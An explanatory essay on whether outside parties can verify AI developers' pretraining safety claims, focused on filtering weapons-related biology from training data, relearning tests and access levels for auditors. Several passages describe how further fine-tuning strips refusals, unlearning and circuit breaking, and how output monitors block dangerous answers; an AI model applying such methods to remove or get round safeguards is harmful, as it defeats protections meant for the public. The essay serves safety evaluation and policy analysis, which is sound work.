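# Whether independent verification of developers' safety claims requires outside pretraining access

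## What do developers claim about pretraining, and what would check it?

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers publish safety documents, some of which include claims about pretraining, such as that the company removed dangerous material from the collection beforehand or that doing so would not have helped. Researchers disagree about whether anyone outside the company can check these claims. Some hold that outsiders must be able to pretrain models themselves, at a scale close to the developer's. Others answer that the company's own staff can run the experiments more cheaply, and that access for auditors is enough. Much of the disagreement depends on which claim is being checked, because showing that a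 company took some step requires different evidence from showing what the step achieved.

### How a language model comes about

A developer starts with a corpus, the text from which the model will learn. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5 on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Developers then clean the corpus by removing duplicates, broken pages and, if they choose, whole subjects.

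The model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that does. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after the tokens before it. Over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, the model learns grammar, facts and programming skills because they help predict text, without anyone picking the facts one at a time. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that model capabilities "directly distill their training corpora".

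The developer saves the weights at intervals during pretraining. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the last one is the base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations, and in reinforcement learning, the training software rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. A developer can start post-training several times from one checkpoint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one version for general ability and another on safety data, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint, and then merging the two into a single model.

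At release, the last stage, some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model through an interface, while others publish an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and alter. Large developers usually also publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with a summary of the evaluations the company ran before deployment. Many of the claims at issue here appear in such cards.

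### Taking dangerous text out of the corpus

Pretraining data filtering removes selected documents or tokens from the corpus, before or during pretraining, so that the model does not learn from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes one such filter in detail. The team wanted models that know little of the biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every document in the corpus for those terms. More than 90% of the documents passed this search and needed no further review. The team trained a small model, called a classifier, to tell the target material from ordinary biology. It scored the remaining documents, and any that scored above a threshold were removed. The classifier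 used 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model.

Filtering pretraining data is meant to address a weakness of post-training. A model that has learned to refuse a question may still hold the answer in its weights, and anyone with the weights can train the refusal away. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, often fewer, consistently undo existing protections. Knowledge that never entered the weights should be much harder to extract, and their filtered models resisted such training for far longer. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising but difficult, because filters cost money, make mistakes and can damage the quality of the corpus, and because whether a passage is harmful can depend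 on context.

### One sentence, four claims

What developers publish about their filters is often brief. For Fable 5, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". A more ambitious sentence, invented here for illustration, might run as follows:

> We used a classifier to remove texts on enhancing pathogens from our pretraining data. This leaves the model unable to give a novice useful help with such work, and we expect the same protection in our larger models.

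The first kind of claim is a process claim, a statement about what the developer did, such as filtering the training data. Records can settle whether it is true: the corpus before and after filtering, the classifier and its threshold, and the logs that tie the filtered corpus to the training run. But a true process claim may still give the reader little information. O'Brien and colleagues built one filter that removed every document with enough blocked terms and another that, in the last phase of pretraining, used a classifier to keep some of those documents. In that phase the stricter filter removed 9.36% of the documents and the milder one 4.96%, and "we filtered the data" would be an honest description of either. A legal duty to publish a summary of the training data does not solve this problem by itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies a gap between the goals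 of such rules and the disclosures they require, and another between the rules on paper and their enforcement.

Readers can also mistake a purpose for a result. Beam's developers write that they applied filtering steps "to reduce safety risks", which says what they did and why but does not commit them to any particular reduction.

The statement that a model is "unable to give a novice useful help" is a capability claim, meaning it is about what the finished model can or cannot do. Testers can examine it without knowing how the model was trained, but they need the model, good questions and persistence. Inability is hard to establish because a better prompt or a little further training might succeed where earlier attempts failed. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, turn statements from system cards into test prompts. If no test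 contradicts a statement, they record "no counterexample observed" rather than calling it verified. The choice of test matters as much as the number of attempts. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* criticises companies that test a model on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim a broad ability. Claims of inability can overreach in the same way. A low score on a multiple-choice biology test supports the statement that the model knows little of what the test covers, but it isn't enough to show that the model cannot help a novice.

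According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI used to say that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but later said that their strongest models might have them. The companies now rely on blocking harmful outputs and preventing theft of the model weights. The post's author had already judged that the companies' test reports did not support the earlier claims.

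"Which leaves" is the hardest part of the invented sentence to check. It is an effect claim because it implies that the filter caused the inability. Suppose that the filtered model scores 30% on a four-option test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. The effect of the filter is s(U) − s(F), where s(F) is this score and s(U) is the score of a twin that the developer trained in the same way on the unfiltered corpus. The filter had a large effect if the twin would have scored 70%, but almost none if it would have scored 32%, perhaps because the corpus held little of the material to begin with or because the model was too small to absorb it. Testing the filtered model alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it scores 30% in both.

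A matched pair of models, trained identically except for the measure under test, would therefore settle the matter. Ideally there would be several pairs, since two runs of the same recipe with different random starting points do not finish with identical scores. But the unfiltered model may not exist, because a developer who believes in its filter has no commercial reason to train a second full-sized model without it. The previous generation is a poor substitute because it usually differs in size, data and method.

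Claims about the effects of post-training are easier to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, take the example of a claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback cuts toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. They say a reviewer needs the training configuration, the reward model, the evaluation pipeline and the base checkpoint to evaluate it. Developers rarely release the reward model or the pipeline, but they have all four, and the base checkpoint serves as the comparison model because post-training starts from it. A pretraining measure such as a filter has no ready-made comparison model. One has to be trained without the filter from the point where it first acts, which for most filters is the start of training, so the comparison takes roughly as much compute as another pretraining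 run. The filter itself may take less than 1% of that.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a small unfiltered baseline, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, the same number that each filtered model received. They trained only until the models reached 50% accuracy on a public biology test, saving the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments.

The invented sentence ends by extrapolating that the effect will hold in larger or later models. The natural evidence would be matched pairs at several sizes, which would show whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get bigger. There is reason to expect a change. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions early work in which language models acquired knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and a larger model might infer more of what a filter removed. Only a pair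 at the larger size would settle the question, but developers extrapolate to avoid the cost of training that pair. Moshood and colleagues exclude statements about plans and anticipated capabilities when they collect claims from system cards, so their collection leaves out this kind of claim before any testing starts.

Real sentences can also mix these kinds of claim. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, the newsletter writer thezvi writes that the model is weaker at cyber offence and biological threats "in part by avoiding relevant training". This combines a process claim (Anthropic avoided some training), a capability claim (the model is weaker) and an effect claim (avoiding that training partly explains the weakness). Only a comparison could show how much the avoidance contributed.

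### "We tried it and it does not work"

A developer may also report that it tested a measure and found that it had no effect, or one too small to matter. This is a safety claim because it justifies leaving the measure out. It is also an effect claim, so checking it requires the same matched pair.

To check a claim that a pretraining filter "does not work", a reviewer would have to know what the developer means by it. The filter may have failed to lower the dangerous ability, or lowered it but removed useful knowledge too. It may have worked well but cost more than the developer wanted to spend. It may also have had side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites research in which models that had seen less undesired text in pretraining became harder to train to refuse correctly. The reviewer would also have to see the filter, because a crude classifier can fail where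 a good one would have succeeded.

Outsiders can check a claim that filtering worked more easily than a developer's reasons for abandoning it. When a developer filters its corpus and releases the model, testers can at least probe that model for the missing knowledge. If it abandons filtering instead, the released model has no such gap to probe, and the trial runs behind the decision stay inside the company. In academic work, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues published their negative results on a different measure, training on synthetic documents, with an appendix on the experiments and prompts they had used.

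### Checking, repeating, and testing the idea elsewhere

"Independent verification" can mean any of three activities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" only for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Inspection may be enough to verify a developer's claim about a particular model if the claim concerns a process and the records are good.

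Repeating the developer's experiment means running it again with the same corpus, code and settings to see whether the result is the same. This can catch mistakes and lucky runs, but it requires the developer to share the materials, and any flaw in the original design carries over.

Outsiders can test the same idea on other data without the developer's corpus or consent. O'Brien and colleagues did this with DCLM, a public corpus, and their own filter. Their results bear on whether filtering can work at all, but don't show whether Anthropic's classifier caught what it should have in the data for Fable 5. Even if they had found no effect, a developer with a better classifier could still have been right about its own model. Outsiders who want to pretrain models often want to test the idea, while auditors want to check the developer's claim, so a good argument for giving one group access may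 not support giving it to the other.

### Forms of access

Outsiders can check these claims with anything from a public chat window to a training run of their own. The middle rows of the table draw on *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and on Brundage and colleagues.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do with it |
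|---|---|
| Public interface | Query the released product with the developer's safeguards switched on |
| Black-box access before release | Query the model early, sometimes in a version without refusals or with its written reasoning visible |
| Grey-box access | See some internals as well, such as the probabilities the model gives to each token |
| White-box access | Read weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model |
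| Audit access | Inspect data, code, training records and governance records, and interview staff |
| Embedded evaluator | Work inside the company for a period with some of an employee's access |
| Commissioned experiment | Design a training run that the developer's staff carry out |
| Own pretraining run | Choose the corpus and the recipe and train from scratch, at small scale or near the developer's |

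The rows are not cumulative. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may know nothing about its training corpus, and an auditor may read every training log without permission to fine-tune the model.

Most current outside evaluations fall near the top of the table. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically get black-box access, limited information and days instead of weeks. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, the highest being white-box access with comprehensive information. They had capability claims in mind, and evaluators can find out what an existing model can do without a second pretraining run. Brundage and colleagues go further and would give auditors secure access to a company's training processes and to records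 of how it allocates its computers. They rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the highest level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

### How many published claims can anyone check?

At the other extreme, a reader has only what the developer published. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chaudhury took 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public artifacts by 12 model creators. He used a six-field rubric to score whether a reader could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. Most failures came from ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test protocol, or no access to the context in which the developer ran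 the evaluation.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and with 61 claims the percentage could change considerably in another sample. Other studies point the same way. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from model cards on the hosting site Hugging Face and from reports of HELM, a public benchmark project, and found 38.1% of all claims and 26.3% of safety claims well supported. Moshood and colleagues used a looser standard, whether prompting the model could yield any relevant evidence, and 29 of 56 safety claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 met that standard. Most of the others concerned internal matters or test procedures that nobody can reproduce by querying the model.

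None of the three main faults Chaudhury identifies is a shortage of computing power. Developers could fix all of them with clearer sentences, fuller protocols and shared test material, and he proposes a disclosure standard to that end. But his sample covers claims of every sort, and better disclosure cannot supply a comparison model that nobody trained. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule that would fit that case, under which authors who cannot share their evidence, even in confidence, narrow the claim to what the remaining evidence supports. A developer without an unfiltered comparison model would then report its filter and its test score, and drop the words "which leaves" from its claim.

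## Why do insiders and outsiders disagree about data filtering?

In August 2025, two teams, one inside Anthropic and one outside the big AI companies, published a comparison that system cards usually lack, between models trained on filtered text and otherwise matching models trained on unfiltered text. Both found that filtering lowered the models' scores on a test of dangerous knowledge and did little harm to their other abilities. Yet in 2026 an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and had decided against it. The outside team has released its models and code. Anthropic's public account consists of a blog post about the experiments and one employee's short explanation of the decision.

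### What the outside team trained

O'Brien and colleagues first trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens, half of it fresh web text and half instruction-following examples and academic writing. They included more science in the second phase than a comparable open recipe does, because they wanted the unfiltered model to learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference.

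It is hard to make two models differ only in whether their training data was filtered, because deleting documents also shrinks the corpus and lowers its share of scientific text. The team made up the missing tokens by training the filtered models twice on a small part of the corpus. For the second phase of the milder filter, it also added documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same.

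The keyword list had 6,178 terms, and a document containing two or more of them counted as suspect. In a test on labelled documents, this search caught 98% of the target material. But when the test included suspect pages from the web corpus, only 44% of what it flagged was target material. The strict filter deleted everything the search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase. It must have removed a good deal of harmless biology, but the team preferred that to missing target material.

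The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training, and most of that went to building it. About half went to having a language model write artificial examples to train the classifier, and less than a third went to running the classifier over the corpus.

### How much did the filtered models know?

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that biology experts wrote. Its questions are harmless but closely related to knowledge that would help someone develop a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

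The test is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and that three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options, without the questions. They therefore discarded the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way and kept the other 868. They also used a harder format, called cloze, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

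| Model | WMDP-Bio, 868 harder questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU (general knowledge, 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models score near chance only on the cloze questions, though people often describe all the results that way. On multiple choice, they still beat guessing by nine or ten points. The team suspects that its models learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of that margin, but some may come from biology the models learned from text the filter missed.

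The size of the effect depends on the test. On the original test, which includes the easy questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strictly filtered one 39.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the strict filter removed about 46% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. It removed about 42% of that advantage on the harder multiple-choice questions and all of it on cloze. These results all come from one filter and one pair of models.

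The general scores hardly changed, and the model with the milder filter scored higher on average than the unfiltered one. Removing virology text is unlikely to make a model better at completing stories. The team released one model per recipe, so differences of a point or two, including the strict filter's small loss on MMLU, may be due to chance.

### Further training, and the open book

For anyone who publishes weights, the more important result is that filtering withstood attack better than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on expert papers about the subject the filter had targeted, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models recovered some knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model, and they resisted this training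 more than ten times as long as models that relied on circuit breaking. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand, and the team doesn't claim that 10,000 is a lot. The main obstacle may be finding good data. The WMDP tests and their collections of papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to build, which a state laboratory could afford but a lone amateur probably could not.

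The filter failed completely when the information was supplied to the model from outside. The team tested this with 1,000 questions, each of which a layperson could answer after reading the abstract of one particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking resisted this better, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the defences held when the model was both trained further and given the abstract.

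The result also applies only to filtering technical knowledge. Other teams had filtered toxic text and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of those teams' models and found no consistent gain in resistance. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but does little about tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, which need no special knowledge. This conjecture would explain why some studies find that filtering works and others find that it backfires.

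### Anthropic's pairs

Anthropic's researchers studied a wider subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on a corpus from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. They built the filtered corpus from a larger starting pool so that both corpora had the same number of examples. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

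On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, and the team reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. The plain difference is 2.9 points, which is less than 9% of 33.7. The larger figure comes from subtracting the chance score c from both accuracies before dividing:

(s(F) − c) / (s(U) − c) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Comparing with guessing is reasonable because a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. Suppose a model knows the answer to some share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives about 12% for the unfiltered model and 8% for the filtered one. For every hundred questions, filtering therefore took away about four of the twelve answers the model had known.

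The 33% figure is also uncertain. The team gives each score as plus or minus 0.4 points, so the cut could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The figure also comes from just one of the classifier thresholds the team tried. The post shows the curves for the others, which is more than most developers publish, but a result at a threshold chosen after the fact tends to look a little better than it would on a fresh test.

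Another difficulty is that the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, whereas the outside team's baseline scored 27.8 points above guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models and the sets of questions differed. Still, an experiment with so little knowledge to remove is weak evidence about a model that can answer most of the questions, and the post does not test whether its result extends to such a model.

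Chen and colleagues also found small side effects. Performance on prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly at the filtering threshold they chose. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. They left the question of whether further training brings the filtered knowledge back to future work.

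### The best classifier made the worst filter

Before training any models, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of spotting harmful text. They ranked them by F1, a standard score that combines precision P (the share of flagged documents that are really harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions on what counts as harmful, scored highest at 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples came second with 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so the team used the small model to scan it. They tried the small model alone, with a list of harmful names, and in a two-step filter that also used Sonnet.

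The list of names made no consistent difference. The two-step filter, which included the top-scoring classifier, failed altogether, and the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The team dropped that filter and kept the small classifier on its own.

The classifier that did better in testing made a worse filter. The team had no labelled documents to test with, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmful ones answered WMDP questions, and the harmless ones answered ordinary science questions from MMLU. Real web pages are messier than this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may have misled them, or that written instructions capture "harmful" less well than examples do. It can't have helped that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also used as a classifier, grading documents it had written.

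This is the post's most useful finding on the question of access. An inspector with the code, the threshold and the F1 scores would have had good reason to approve the two-step filter. The team discovered that it did not work when they trained a model on the filtered data. This supports running the experiment, but not having outsiders run it, because insiders ran this one and published a result that made their own best classifier look bad. A hand-labelled test set of real documents might also have caught the fault at much lower cost.

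### "Not the right fit"

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not adopted filtering of chemical and biological weapons information from training data. He began with the benefits, saying that if a model knows nothing about a dangerous subject, nobody can trick it into helping, and thieves who steal its weights gain nothing on that subject.

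His main objection was that filtering is either too narrow or too broad. Removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. He wrote that more research might have improved those results, but would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists doing legitimate work. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do their own research with search tools, and said that attempts to filter that material too had not given enough assurance. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that watch a conversation and block dangerous content, because the company can update them when someone finds a way around them.

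Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, and didn't say whether he meant the August 2025 experiments or later ones. His summary could fit the August results. A researcher asking whether filtering does anything might see the 2.9-point reduction as a 33% cut, while a safety team deciding whether a model is safe to release might see it as a small effect.

The safety team's standard also differs from a test of facts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company requires stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It adds that most of the danger lies in long processes and repeated conversations, and that the safeguards are not meant to stop someone extracting a single well-known fact, such as a chemical formula.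 Because the WMDP benchmark consists of single facts, a large fall in a model's score doesn't establish that the model has dropped below the threshold, nor does a small fall establish that filtering is useless for someone with other aims.

On search tools, the outsiders' own experiment supports Wei. Their filtered models did well once they had the right abstract to read, and an AI agent with a browser can fetch abstracts. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, the agent could still look that knowledge up, so the developer would need a monitor to stop it. If the monitor works, it is unclear what the filter adds.

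O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could give the model a search engine could use the search engine directly, so the model's added help may be limited. That is fair for simple facts but less so for an agent that reads fifty papers and puts the steps in order. A better reply is that monitors only work where the developer runs the model. Once a company publishes the weights or has them stolen, it can no longer monitor conversations, and the only protection left is whatever the weights lack. Wei was writing about a company that keeps its weights private, while O'Brien and colleagues were writing about models that anyone can download. Much of the disagreement goes away once each claim specifies which case it covers.

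Commenters also suggested that a capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology, as the scientists who first discovered them did. Neither experiment tests this. If they are right, filtering would become less effective as models improve, and to limit a strong model, developers would also have to remove the general science. Nobody in the exchange offered measurements, which would have to come from pairs of models at several sizes.

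### Six questions for Anthropic

A member of the outside team, speaking in a personal capacity, welcomed Wei's account but thought the community needed more evidence before changing its mind either way. The team member also asked Anthropic six good questions, most of which could be answered from records.

| Question | What a document could show | What would take a training run |
|---|---|---|
| How far did dangerous knowledge fall, and how far did neighbouring harmless knowledge fall with it, compared with an unfiltered model? | Both models' scores on both kinds of test | The unfiltered twin, if Anthropic never trained one |
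| Was the filter a simple list of words or a careful pipeline? | The code, the threshold and the share of text removed | Whether a better filter would have changed the result |
| If neighbouring knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it with extra safe material? | The training records | Whether restoring it would have worked |
| Did Anthropic replace the deleted documents with harmless ones from the same field? | The make-up of the filtered corpus | How much the replacement matters |
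| Were the tests textbook questions, or practical tasks that experts designed? | The tests themselves | Nothing, if Anthropic kept the models: testers can run new tests on them |
| Did Anthropic run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones? | The list of runs, with sizes and dates | The result that an extrapolation stood in for |

The middle column covers what Anthropic did, and the right-hand column covers what would have happened if it had done something else. Only the middle column is needed to check whether Wei's account is accurate, and a few pages from Anthropic would be enough for that. The outside researcher also wanted a study of how the effect of filtering changes with model size, which might answer many of the six questions. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had hoped to do one but lacked the computing power. The researcher would have been delighted to read Anthropic's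 version if the company had already done one internally.

Wei's central argument, that filtering would "likely" have required removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry, is a forecast about a filter that, by his own account, Anthropic did not finish developing, so no record can confirm it. The outside team has some evidence against it. Its models lost much of their WMDP-Bio score while their general scores held up, and the researcher said that replacing deleted documents with ordinary biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. But the team itself describes those models as small and mediocre, and the test covered textbook knowledge, so the results don't refute a forecast about a model that might assist a real laboratory.

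The researcher also proposed a way to limit the harm to science. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered text and then make two versions of it. Nearly everyone would use the version without the sensitive knowledge, while registered biologists would get one further trained on the removed text. Wei's complaint about lost usefulness would then apply only to the general version, whose users seldom need advanced virology. Finding out whether a model can fully learn the material it missed would again require training one. The outside team's attack experiments give slight reason for doubt, because 300 million tokens of expert text did not bring their filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one, although a developer could supply far more.

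Part of the question is a value judgment about how much help to honest biologists is worth giving up for a given reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about this. Outside training runs would show more clearly how much help filtering takes away, but Anthropic, or a regulator, would still have to decide whether the reduction in risk justifies the loss.

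### What the released models add

Anthropic's released models do not provide a clear public test of filtering at full scale. One commenter on Wei's statement wrote, without giving a source, that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below its threshold, and that the attempt had not clearly succeeded. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes the data preparation in one sentence, listing classification among the filtering methods without specifying what the classifiers were meant to detect.

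Anthropic said publicly that it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Its list of the measures that met its deployment standard included live classifiers, monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and access controls, but not data filtering. This is consistent with the commenter's account but doesn't confirm it. Even if the account is right, "not conclusively below the threshold" is weak evidence of what the filter did. Without an unfiltered Opus 4 for comparison, no one outside Anthropic can tell whether the filter did nothing or turned a clearly dangerous model into a borderline one.

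After *Deep Ignorance* appeared, a member of the outside team wrote that its positive results, and Anthropic's, were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results, and called for more open research on pretraining. The three groups' findings do not necessarily conflict, because results vary with the method. The same filter gave the outside team a cut of 42%, 46% or 100%, depending on the test, and Anthropic's results ranged from a useful cut to a slight increase, depending on the classifier. OpenAI's negative results mean little until readers know the filter, baseline and test it used, and whether it aimed to lower a score or to make a model safe to publish.

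Developers tend to leave that information out. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google's Gemma team had said publicly about filtering harmful material from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

The sentence in the Opus 4 card reappears, almost word for word, in Anthropic's 2026 descriptions of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says that it used the same chemical and biological misuse protections as for Claude Opus 5 and treated the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", one of its categories for such risks. The word "classification" in the repeated sentence could refer to a filter for weapons knowledge, spam or low-quality pages, and the sentence would be true in each case. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether Anthropic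 still filters for dangerous subjects, a simple fact about its process that the company could state in one line.

A remark in thezvi's commentary that Opus 5 is weaker at some dangerous tasks partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training does not settle whether Anthropic filters its pretraining data either. "Training" there may mean post-training rather than the pretraining corpus. If it means the corpus, Anthropic is filtering, at least for some subjects. Wei allowed for that. He thought the balance could differ for threats other than chemical and biological weapons, and gave research papers on how to keep AI systems under control as an example of text that a developer might reasonably remove.

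## What can outsiders tell from the finished model?

Anthropic's system cards leave open whether the company removed weapons-related text from the training data of its recent models. Outsiders can still test the models without access to that data or to company records. They can learn a lot about what a model can do, but much less about why. When a model scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, it may never have learned the material, post-training may have taught it not to answer, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

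### Getting past the refusals

Someone who uses the public interface is testing the whole service. A separate monitor may block an answer that the model wrote, and the user cannot always tell this from a refusal by the model. If the model gives real help with a task even once, the claim that it cannot do so is false. A failed attempt shows only that this service did not help this tester. That result may not carry over to another product built on the same model because, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, one model can behave very differently from one application to the next.

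Testers learn more from a version of the model without refusals. Some developers give evaluators access to one, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that a few steps of further training also undo "unlearning", a family of post-training methods meant to erase a subject from a finished model. If a model's score on a four-option test rises from 30% to 60% after a few such steps on harmless text, most of the knowledge behind the higher score was probably already in the weights. If the score stays at 30%, and better prompts, worked examples and tools don't help either, the testers have good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but they still don't know whether filtering the pretraining data is the reason.

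Testers who have the weights can also look for the knowledge in the model's internal activations, or run a relearning test, in which they train the model on the subject and see how quickly it learns. Developers of closed models won't hand over the weights, but Tlaie and Farrell describe what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its parameters. That would be enough for a relearning test. Remote access also creates a risk of theft, which is why much of their paper is about security.

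### How fast does the knowledge come back?

The relearning test rests on the idea that a model needs less training to recover suppressed knowledge than to learn a subject for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues relied on this idea when they trained their filtered models on expert papers. The tester trains the model on a subject and counts the tokens it needs before its loss on fresh texts about that subject falls to a target chosen in advance. Loss is the average of −log p, which pretraining lowers, so a lower loss on medical text means the model predicts medical text better.

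Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the test to compare several pretraining measures. At EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, they pretrained models of four sizes, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their basic filter removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of the tokens in the corpus. Their own method, DETER, used the same filter, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it also took one step on some of the removed documents to make the correct next token less probable. They also tested a filter that hides single tokens instead of whole documents, and an unlearning method called RMU, which they applied to the document-filtered model after pretraining. The target was the loss of a model of the same size trained on the full corpus.

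Millions of medical tokens needed to reach the target:

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to catch up as the model with the document filter alone, and its loss on general text hardly changed. Before any further training, the largest RMU model did worse on medical questions than the suppressed model and far worse than the model with only the document filter. An outsider relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the RMU model knew the least about medicine, since it caught up after 0.15 million tokens.

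Slow relearning therefore doesn't show which measure a developer used. In a separate experiment at the smallest size, suppression slowed relearning even without a filter, so a developer that had never filtered its corpus could do well on a test meant to detect filtering. Slow relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organise it differently. They suggest that a larger model trained on unfiltered text might have room to keep the knowledge despite the suppression.

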